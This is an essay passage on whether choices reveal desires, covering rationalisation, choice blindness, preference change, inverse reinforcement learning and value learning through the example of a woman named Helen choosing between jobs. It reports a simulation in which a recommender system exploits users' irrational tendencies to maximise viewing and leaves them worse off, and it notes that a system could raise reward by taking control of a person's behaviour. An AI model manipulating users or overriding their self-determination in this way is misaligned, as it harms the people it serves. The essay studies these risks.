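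A defender of weighing could reply that a theory of what is good for Helen isn't meant to predict her behaviour, so it doesn't matter that her choices can't refute it. But to advise her, the theory must still rule out at least one of the jobs as a mistake before she chooses. Otherwise she learns nothing from consulting it.

### Explaining any pattern of choices

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would choose from every set of options, but not why. A single ranking can explain all the choices only if, whenever the person chooses an option from a set, she also chooses it from every subset that contains it. When that fails, the observer can use several rankings and require only that each choice be the best available option on at least one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with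 N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices.

Suppose Helen's options are the job abroad (A), the post near her mother (B), and the part-time work and the novel (C). She would take A over B, B over C, and C over A, and she would take A if all three were available. No single ranking fits, because her choices between pairs form a cycle. But the ranking A, B, C explains every choice except C over A, and the ranking C, A, B explains that one.

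For the general proof, let b be any option that the person does not choose from the full list. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she chooses something other than b, the ranking that starts with her choice explains it. If she chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the list, and a ranking that starts with a missing option has b as its best available option. If b is the post near Helen's mother, this method gives the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, which also explain all four of her choices.

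With three options there are 24 possible patterns of choice, since Helen can choose in two ways from each of the three pairs and in three ways from the full list. Only six of them fit a single ranking. Each of the other 18 can be explained with two rankings, so an observer who is free to pick two rankings after seeing her choices can never be wrong.

The observer might not even identify the right desires. Helen ranks the jobs A, B, C for her career and C, A, B for her novel, so the observer might conclude that she cares about these two things. But her ranking for her mother (B, C, A) also puts C above A, so her choices fit "career and mother" exactly as well as "career and novel".

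Kalai and colleagues propose judging such explanations by how many rankings they need, with fewer rankings making an explanation more meaningful. They also prove that the proportion of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero as the number of options, N, grows. Explaining someone's choices among 20 options with two rankings would therefore be a discovery, but explaining them with 19 would not.

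Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rankings is an imperfect guide. Explaining the choices of someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake requires four rankings if there are 16 slices, though the obvious explanation is that she doesn't want to look greedy. They agree that if we know about such a motive, we should add it to the description of her options. This is sensible, but anyone who may add motives after seeing which slice she took can explain any choice.

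### Adding desires to a fixed rule

In the account by Kalai and colleagues, one ranking decides each choice, much as one desire at a time rules Plato's democratic man. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study models that combine the preferences of several "selves", which could be Helen's desires, in every choice. They show that such models are usually no easier to refute. Even if a researcher specifies completely how the preferences combine, the model typically has no testable implications unless she also limits the number of selves.

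We can see why by applying the zero-one rule to whichever options are available. Suppose an observer thinks Helen cares only about her career. He expects her to take A over B, A over C and B over C, and to take A from all three. The choices between pairs turn out as expected, but she takes B from all three. Instead of changing the rule, he adds a desire for adventure and a desire for quiet:

| Desire | A: job abroad | B: post near her mother | C: part-time work and the novel |
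|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adventure | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |

With only two options available, the rule is a majority vote. The rankings for adventure and quiet are always opposite, so they cancel out, and her career desire determines the result as before. With all three available, B scores almost as high on each of those two desires as that desire's top option, so B wins. The observer's account now explains the awkward choice and still fits all the others.

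He could deal with further surprises by adding more desires, so the number he needs depends on how many choices fail to fit. Ambrus and Rozen find that the relationship is linear. In an earlier version of their paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), they find that no more than five "reasons" are usually needed for each "mistake", for rules that also meet a condition about rescaling.

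These results concern rules whose verdict can depend on which options are available. Adding up fixed scores with fixed weights always produces a single ranking, so a cycle would refute that rule however many desires Helen had. But the observer can save the rule by redescribing the options. If taking B when C is available counts as a different option from taking B when C is unavailable, Helen may have different desires about the two, and the cycle disappears.

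### Reasons for choices people did not make

The theorems show that a false account could fit someone's choices perfectly. Psychologists have studied how often people give such accounts of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by differences between the pairs, though there were none.

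In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People reported only 13% of these swaps, and in most of the unreported ones they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

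Later experiments have reproduced the effect with tastes, smells, moral opinions and political attitudes, though detection rates vary widely. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers written by an AI system, then, in four trials each, showed them the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 altered answers. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents objected to about 10% of the swaps at the time, but more than half were detected when researchers asked about them afterwards.

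That gap suggests many people notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer swapped 8 of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and they rarely mistook other trials for swaps. Their pupils also widened more when the computer showed them the wrong picture, whether or not they objected. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

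Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are much less blind to their own choices than the earlier work implied. Their evidence is strong for colour photographs but weaker for faces. When they repeated the experiment with black-and-white faces, 23 people identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Very few pictures in the main experiment went completely unnoticed, so the pupil measurements can't show whether people sometimes miss a swap altogether.

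Even if people usually notice the swaps, the experiments show how easily they produce reasons for choices they didn't make. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. Those eight were being polite or cooperative, while people who miss a swap are mistaken, but a listener might not be able to tell the difference. In Wu's experiment, the explanations people gave after missing a swap were as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write.

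The choices in these studies mattered little, and people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident of their choice. Helen would certainly notice if she accepted a job abroad and ended up in her mother's village. She could more easily be wrong about what decided a close choice, and hers is close by the raw totals, with A leading B by only 11 to 10.

### Liking an option more after choosing it

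Choosing may also change what a person wants. If so, Helen could honestly report the desires she has now and still misdescribe the ones she had when she chose. Psychologists have studied this since 1956 with Jack Brehm's *free-choice paradigm*. Participants rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The standard explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about rejecting something with good points and choosing something with bad points, so they adjust their preferences to ease the discomfort.

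Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change, because ratings are inexact. Suppose someone's true liking for two cities is 6 and 8, but on the day she rates both 7. She is likely to choose the city she really prefers, which reveals a difference that her ratings missed. When she rates the cities again, her ratings will on average be closer to 6 and 8. If they are exactly 6 and 8, the researcher will record that the chosen city rose by 1 and the rejected one fell by 1.

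Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which could not have caused the movement. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem Chen and Risen offered in support is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered and the experimental result doesn't depend on it.

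Preferences still change after correcting for this effect, though estimates of how much differ. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four corrected studies and found an average change of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average change of 0.40, with no sign that journals had published only positive results.

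Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect of choosing on later preferences in a large experiment with real money. They first offered each participant a lottery alongside an obviously better or obviously worse one, selected at random. This random pairing determined whether people chose or rejected the original lottery, so their choice revealed nothing about their tastes. Participants then chose between the original lottery and a new one, and they picked the original almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it.

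This result and the one from Enisman and colleagues concern different kinds of choice, so they need not conflict. When one lottery is plainly better, choosing it means giving up nothing attractive, so there is no inner conflict to ease. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that they did not test choices involving trade-offs. Helen's choice is a trade-off, so the 43 studies are a better guide to her case, and they suggest that a modest change is likely. That could be enough to put B ahead. If accepting B raised its total from 10 to 10.6 and lowered A's from 11 to 10.4, a table filled in after the decision would make it look justified.

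### Weights that depend on the question

Both complaints assume that Helen had definite weights before she chose. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic questioned this assumption with experiments on *preference reversals*, first published in 1971. They offered people two bets of similar average value, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the likely win but put a higher price on the bet with the large prize. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless methods had caused the effect and tried to eliminate it in 1979, but they reproduced it.

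A common explanation is that people give the size of the prize more weight when naming a sum of money. On this view, people construct a preference when asked rather than look up a stored one, and the way of asking affects the result. Helen might give her career more weight when comparing salaries than when imagining an ordinary Sunday, and neither weight would be one she already had.

Some results of this kind have held up better than others. In 2003, Dan Ariely and colleagues reported that people would pay much more for ordinary goods after considering an arbitrary high price, but later attempts to repeat this found much smaller effects. People do not construct all their preferences on the spot. Helen's love for her mother does not depend on how someone phrases a question, though exactly how she weighs it against her career might.

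If preferences are partly constructed, a person's account of a choice can be sincere and fit the choice without being accurate, because there was no earlier weighting to describe. Helen would then need to decide what weights to use from now on, and the objection applies again if she changes them with each choice.

### What rationalisation can teach

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends rationalisation in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). He accepts that a rationalisation gives a false account of what caused an action. But he argues that much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social convention, which often contain useful information that people cannot put into words. A person who asks which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopts them, turns some of this information into a form she can reason with.

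Suppose Helen has phoned her mother every evening for years without thinking about it. When someone asks why, she says that her mother gets lonely after dark. This was never her reason, but it may well be true, and it may explain why the habit lasted. By inventing this explanation, she has learned something about what her mother needs, and she can now ask whether a neighbour's visits would help as much if she went abroad.

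Habits can also mislead. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who sees a shampoo she has bought before and infers that she must like it, having forgotten that it was on special offer. Similarly, if Helen phones only because her family expects it, she might mistake a convention for her own desire when she explains why she phones.

Cushman's argument answers the charge of insincerity well, since an account that is wrong about the past can still improve later decisions. But it doesn't defend an account that has no effect on those decisions. If Helen concludes that she cares about her mother's loneliness and then drops the idea whenever it is inconvenient, she hasn't learned anything from it.

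### How many desires the evidence supports

Someone who wants to explain Helen's choices can also charge a price for each ranking used. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, assumes that people sometimes make errors, so a good account needn't fit every choice. She picks the number of rankings, k, that minimises

k + λεₖ

where εₖ is the smallest number of choices that k rankings leave unexplained. Each extra ranking must explain at least 1/λ further choices to earn its place. She sets this price slightly above the number of errors that we should expect in the data.

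Her example uses a study by Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur of milk purchases by 500 Danish households. A single preference leaves 179 of the 500 observations unexplained. A second explains 100 of these, a third 53, a fourth 18 and a fifth the last 8. Five preferences therefore fit the data perfectly. But if 2% of the observations are errors, a preference must explain at least ten to count as real, which rules out the fifth. An error rate of 5% would leave only three preferences, and 15% only two.

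Liang proves that this method finds the true number of preferences if there is enough data, errors are rare, and the preferences lead to sufficiently different choices. The method also needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate, which may not be obtainable from choices alone.

The ranking A, B, C explains three of the four choices in Helen's cycle, so the only evidence for a second ranking is her taking C over A, which could have been a slip. More data would help establish how many rankings she has, but not necessarily which ones. Liang also proves that choices never uniquely identify a set of three or more rankings. They uniquely identify a pair only if each ranking puts the other's favourite last. Helen's career and novel rankings don't meet this condition, because the career ranking puts A first and the novel ranking puts it second.

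### Weighing that could fail

The results above suggest three conditions under which weighing is more than bookkeeping. Helen must list her desires before she chooses, she must use the same weights in every case, and together these must exclude some choices. The scores in her original table show how much each restriction contributes. Suppose she adds them with positive weights, and set ties aside:

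| What Helen settles in advance | Patterns allowed, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Desires and scores, with weights that may change for each set of options | 24 |
| Also the same weights for every set, whatever they are | 6 |
| Also a limit of 1.3 on the novel's weight relative to her career's | 4 |
| Weights of exactly 1, 1 and 1 | 1 |

If the weights can change with each set of options, any choice fits her account. Fixing the weights prevents cycles but still allows every consistent ranking of the jobs. Only a restriction on the weights can narrow down which job she should take, and even the rough limit in the third row rules out the part-time work.

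The desires must be listed in advance because adding a new one later can undo all of this, as adventure and quiet did. The list must also specify which differences between options count. If Helen can decide afterwards that taking a job after turning down a better-paid one is a different option from simply taking that job, fixed weights won't constrain her.

She will choose between these three jobs only once, so "the same weights in every case" has to cover other decisions, real or imagined. Suppose last year she refused a promotion worth 5 points to her career to keep weekends worth 5.5 points to her mother, and she still thinks she was right. That decision is consistent with weights of 1. Now a fourth offer arrives, scoring 5 for her career, 5 for her mother and 2 for the novel. Its total of 12 ranks it above the job abroad, which scores 11, but she finds that she still wants the job abroad.

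To justify this by raising only her career's weight, she would have to set it above 1.2. But then the promotion would have been worth more than 6 points, and refusing it would have been a mistake. She could keep both decisions by giving her career slightly more weight than her mother and cutting the novel's weight to less than half of her mother's. Any weights that do this also put the job abroad well ahead of the part-time work. She can ask whether she accepts that the novel matters so little. If she doesn't, she has to give up one of the two decisions or admit that her scores were wrong.

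Changing the weights is therefore sometimes legitimate, and reflective equilibrium depends on such revisions. A revision is informative if Helen also applies the new weights to her other decisions and accepts that they count against some of those decisions. If she uses the new weights only for this choice and then returns to the old ones, she is rationalising.

These conditions concern only emptiness. A rule that always gave Helen's mother no weight would satisfy them, and so would fixed weights that Helen announced to impress her friends. But if the rule is fixed, her friends can see when she doesn't follow it, because sooner or later it will recommend something she refuses to do.

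## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about desires

Helen's friends know both what she does and the rule she announced. An observer who has only her behaviour can infer her desires only by assuming something about how she turns desires into actions. Economists and computer scientists have both tried to find out how little they need to assume.

### From choices to rewards

The economist Paul Samuelson inferred people's preferences from their choices, a method called *revealed preference*. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a shopper who buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when she could have had 5 apples and 2 oranges for the same money. Her purchase shows that she prefers the first bundle, and if her preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them without anyone measuring her feelings. The method treats every choice as getting the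 person what she wants, even though someone who fails to reach a goal may not have wanted to fail.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies a similar idea to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse method starts with a *policy*, which specifies what a person does in each situation, and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program meant only to imitate someone can use the wrong reward function as long as the imitation is good, but a program meant to learn what that person wants needs the right one.

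*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the function that assigns zero reward to everything. If nothing a person does changes their reward, no other behaviour could earn more, so whatever they do is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function, but the preference for wide margins is the researchers' own assumption and isn't derived from anything they observed.

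Most later methods assume that people choose better actions more often, with some random error:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after action a, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. Suppose Helen has taken the part-time work (C), and on three evenings out of four she watches television instead of writing. The formula then implies that β times the advantage of television over writing is ln 3, or about 1.1. If β is 1, television is better for her by 1.1. If β is 0.1, it is better by 11. If β is −1, she tends to choose the worse option, and writing is better by 1.1. Researchers normally, and reasonably, require β to be positive, but Helen's choices fit a negative β equally well.

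### Three explanations of an evening

Helen's behaviour has at least three plausible explanations, and the right help is different for each.

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| She no longer wants to write the novel | She chooses well | Dropping the novel without guilt |
| She wants to write more than she wants to watch television | She gives in to the moment | Something that blocks the television |
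| She wants to write, but wants rest more | She chooses well | A lighter week, so that she needs less rest |

Blocking the television would help Helen if she is giving in, but it would deprive her of rest if she is exhausted. A system using a reward function that matched her choices perfectly might recommend more television in all three cases.

Observing more of her behaviour might help. If she buys a device on Sunday that blocks the television until Friday, she probably thinks she gives in to the temptation to watch. But she might also buy it to convince her friends that she is a serious writer, or because an advertisement exaggerated what it does. The purchase supports one explanation over the others only if the observer already has some idea of the kinds of mistakes she makes.

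### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this problem is. They represent a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is the result:

p(R) = π

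The observer wants to find R. In the best case, he already knows exactly what Helen would do in every situation, so he has nothing left to learn by watching her.

Even then, any reward function R fits Helen's behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces that behaviour. An assistant trying to help her could therefore go badly wrong. The assistant's *regret* is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward it achieves. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann note that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

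This is not surprising, because an observer who assumes nothing about a person's rationality shouldn't expect to learn much. Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then describe three pairs that are nearly as simple as any explanation of Helen could be:

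- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the smallest immediate reward.

On the first account she wants nothing, on the second everything she does is perfectly rational, and on the third everything she does is a mistake. These accounts are simple because they add only a few instructions to a description of her behaviour. No account that fits can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its reward function must reproduce the behaviour.

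Another pair causes trouble even for someone who rejects those three as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A perfectly rational person with one reward function behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite one. The same reversal works for people between these extremes. Suppose Helen really wants to write and pursues this goal well, except that she gives in to television in the evenings. In the reversed account, she wants not to write and is bad at avoiding it, except in the evenings, when her mistakes work in her favour. Written as a program, the reversed account is longer by only two minus signs, so an observer can't use simplicity to decide whether to help her write or to stop her.

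Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the account most people would call reasonable is more complex than the three absurd ones. A reasonable account must include how strong each bias is, and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also define what counts as irrational, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and can change when they hear a new argument. Finally, despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple rule for separating people's goals from their mistakes. This last argument is only suggestive, but the point about the reversed account doesn't depend on it.

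A programming language in which the correct account is very short would avoid the result, but designing one would require already knowing the correct account. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

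### Looking inside the person

The proof concerns behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to consider whether we could learn more from how Helen reaches her decisions. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think, given the odds, that he doesn't have the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he does. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational for either one, given how she estimates Bob's cards.

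If Alice were a computer program, we could try to tell whether she wants to win or lose by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

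### When the observer knows how Helen errs

An observer who knew Helen's planner would have an easier task. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. Under the model with random error, Helen's behaviour shows how her options in each situation compare, but not how good the situation itself is for her. Observing a person in several environments can often reduce this ambiguity.

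Most of this work assumes that people discount future rewards exponentially, which means that each extra day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. Behavioural evidence suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better:

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Here d(t) is the weight of a reward t steps away, and k measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits are worth 30. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better to her than staying away. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

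What she does depends on how she handles this change of mind. A *resolute* person joins and exercises, because she sticks to her original plan. A *naive* one joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees that she would go home and doesn't join. Only exponential discounting guarantees that such conflicts never arise.

Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts, and whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated, generally can't work out what she would do if she discounted differently. This holds in almost any environment where her actions affect what happens later, provided that the two ways of discounting treat a one-step delay differently. No amount of data from the same environment would help. This matters because helping Helen with her impatience requires working out what she would do if she were more patient.

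We can see the problem by giving Helen's evening the same structure as the gym example. She first decides whether to sit down at her desk, and then whether to write or go back to the television. Here are two possible reward functions:

| | She wants the novel | She likes feeling like a writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting down at her desk | −1 | 1 |
| Writing | −16 | −1 |
| Having written | 30 | 0 |
| Watching television | 0 | 0 |

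A naive Helen with k = 1 behaves identically under both. When she is on the sofa, her best plan that starts with going to the desk is worth 1 in each column, and staying put is worth 0. Once she is at the desk, writing is worth −1 in each column, and television is worth 0. So she tends to sit down at the desk and then leave without writing. If her choices include random error, she also writes equally often under both.

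Without discounting, an evening of writing is worth 13 in the first column, and sitting down and then giving up is worth −1. In the second column, the values are 0 and 1 respectively. Disabling the television once she reached her desk would improve her evening by 14 under the first reward function and make it worse by 1 under the second.

A different situation could distinguish the two Helens. If someone offered her a choice between a finished chapter in her own style and watching television, only the first Helen would have a reason to take the chapter. But the observer can interpret her choice this way only because the example stipulates how she discounts. In reality he would have to guess, and Skalse and Abate (2024) say that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors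 in the inferred reward, although a better model reduced them.

### Choices that express no preference

So far, the observer has assumed that Helen has a preference. Wang argues that choice data can't reveal when options are incommensurable. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, but she could make the same booking if she found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or if she started without a preference and formed one by thinking further.

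Wang also claims that choices can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. This seems right about uncertainty but too strong about indifference. If Helen were exactly indifferent between the job abroad and the post near her mother, a small bonus from the employer abroad should decide the matter. If she still wavered, indifference would be a poor explanation, but she might be unsure which job is better.

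Many researchers make the problem worse by requiring people to pick an option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced comparisons can make a rational person look irrational. Suppose Helen prefers the job abroad with a bonus to the same job without one, but can't rank either against the post near her mother. If a survey forces her to choose, she may pick the job without a bonus over the post, and later the post over the job with a bonus. Her answers then form a cycle, although her only preference among the three options was for the job abroad with a bonus over the same job without one.

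Researchers could let people answer that two options are incommensurable. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because most people don't distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. But an "I can't say" option would still stop a system from attributing to Helen a preference she hasn't expressed, and she could use it without knowing these distinctions.

Recent work on imperfect choosers has produced both negative and positive results. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a negative one about people whose comparisons depend on how much they value each option, how much attention they pay, and which option they choose by default. Whatever values and levels of attention we assume, some set of defaults fits the data. For example, if β is 1 and Helen's habits pull her towards television with a strength of 2 on the scale used earlier, her evening choices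 suggest that writing is better for her by 0.9, instead of worse by 1.1. More choices of the same kind, or a larger model trained on them, would not reveal the size of that pull.

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows that researchers can infer more from choices by assuming more about how people make them. In one example, people differ in how far apart two options must be in a ranking before they can distinguish the options. If researchers assume this structure, they can work out how many people there are of each type from the frequency of each choice. This is useful if the structure is correct, but the frequencies would not establish that it is.

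### Respecting choices without explaining them

Perhaps we could judge what is good for Helen without knowing why she acts as she does. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose relying only on choices that never conflict. They call x *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. When her choices between two options conflict, their criterion leaves those options unranked.

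Unambiguous choices between options never form a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three were available, she could not choose any of them, because another option would rule each one out. But she must choose something, so the cycle is impossible. This argument requires counting her choice from all three options as evidence, as well as her choices from pairs.

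Bernheim and Rangel use an example with the same pattern as Helen's earlier cycle of choices. Helen takes the job abroad (A) over the post near her mother (B), B over the part-time work (C), and C over A, but she takes A when all three are available. A is unambiguously chosen over B, and B over C, but A and C are unranked because she sometimes chooses each when the other is available. A is best of the three because it is the only job that has no other unambiguously chosen over it. If she had taken B or C from the full list instead, that job would have been best by the same reasoning. The criterion therefore picks out as best whichever job she takes from the full list, so it can't help her decide.

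Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can help show whether someone else could improve on a person's choices, but it often gives no answer. Suppose that in the morning Helen would choose to spend the evening writing, but in the evening she chooses television. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choice as an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that affects her choice but not the value of what she gets. Neither activity is then unambiguously chosen over the other. Some people would trust the morning choice because temptation is far away, and others would trust the evening choice because she can then feel how tired she is. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this. Their framework allows an economist to exclude some choices as poor guides to welfare, but the economist must justify excluding them.

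If Helen chose consistently within each condition, and could face every set of options in every condition, the criterion would amount to unanimity between her morning self and her evening self. Unanimity was also the safest way to combine her rankings for career, mother and novel, but it left all three jobs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel avoid assigning weights, but as a result their criterion can rank few of Helen's options when her desires conflict.

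### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach models a person as a perfectly rational agent with true preferences, inside a psychological shell that causes the mistakes. But nobody explains the inner agent's psychology or shows that such an agent exists.

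In an experiment on coffee mugs, students who had received a mug wanted a median price of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see why receiving the mug first should more than double its value. But the experiment doesn't show which price is mistaken, or whether the true value lies between them.

In another experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and they picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of choosing seems a bad reason to want a different snack next week. Again, this doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar would be the correct choice. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. In that case, though, the prices rank the options independently of the customer's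 psychology.

*The econ within or the econ above* replies that purification doesn't require an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This seems a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology, since we can call the student's two prices inconsistent without supposing that an inner agent knows the right one. But she could become consistent by adopting either price or any price between them, so coherence alone does not recover a preference she already had.

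Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person in much the same way. Their reward function corresponds to the inner agent's preferences, and their planner to the shell. They show that behaviour can't reveal where the division lies. Infante and colleagues also raise the possibility that there is no such division. If Helen's wish to rest and her wish to write are both real, and each is stronger at a different time of day, neither has to be a malfunction.

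### Stating the assumptions

People judge each other's desires all the time, and they often agree. A friend who saw Helen staring at a blank page and then turning on the television would probably guess that she wanted to write. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what people really want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong proposes stating these assumptions explicitly and giving them to the learning system.

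Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give several examples of such assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are *meta-preferences*, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires and can specify how to resolve conflicts among a person's preferences. Helen might want her moral values to take priority over her tastes, or want the system to disregard her unconscious prejudices and fears. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, so they expect developers to try some assumptions, see how the system behaves, and revise them.

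This approach carries a risk, because a system that learns to separate Helen's desires from her weaknesses also learns her weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong simulated programs that recommend one video a day out of 1,000. The chance that a user watches a video to the end depends on how well it matches her preferences and how well it exploits her irrational tendencies. A program that knew everything about its users and tried to maximise viewing got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. When a program chose the video each user would like best, users finished only 46% of its videos but were better off. The simulation shows how a program could harm people by using accurate knowledge of them, but not how common such harm is, because the model assumes that only a good match with preferences benefits the user.

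Even a system that had Helen's true reward function would need a rule for how far it may interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system can often increase a person's reward by taking control of her behaviour if she is not fully rational, as it might by making Helen write every evening. They admit that their framework does not yet capture self-determination, so limits on control would have to come from a further normative assumption.

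Helen's meta-preferences come from her, but they may not settle how much each of her desires should count. Suppose she wants her moral values to take priority over her tastes. If caring for her mother is a moral value, and her career and novel are matters of taste, she should take the post near her mother, which does the most for her mother. But she may think of writing as a vocation and count it as a moral value too. If the system then adds her scores for her mother and her novel, the totals are A 1, B 6 and C 9, and she should take the part-time work. Her meta-preference is the same in both cases, but the result depends on how someone classifies the novel and on the decision to add the two scores.

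The system also has to learn Helen's meta-preferences. If it asks her, her answer is another piece of behaviour, and she might say she wants to write more only because she wants to be the kind of person who says that. To treat her answer as accurate, the system needs an assumption about when people describe themselves accurately. That assumption is sensible for many questions, and we make it with our friends, but Helen's answers can't establish it, because using them as evidence already relies on it.

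So Armstrong's approach still faces the weighting problem, but it has the advantage that the weights come from written assumptions. If an assistant's designers state that it treats caring for a parent as a moral value and writing a novel as a taste, Helen can tell them they are wrong before it starts turning down writing work on her behalf.

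## How training on human choices sets the weights

Helen can correct an assistant whose designers have written down how much each of her desires counts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard method for training chatbots, training sets these weights implicitly from people's choices between pairs of responses, and the weights can differ greatly from the strength of anyone's desires.

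### From comparisons to scores

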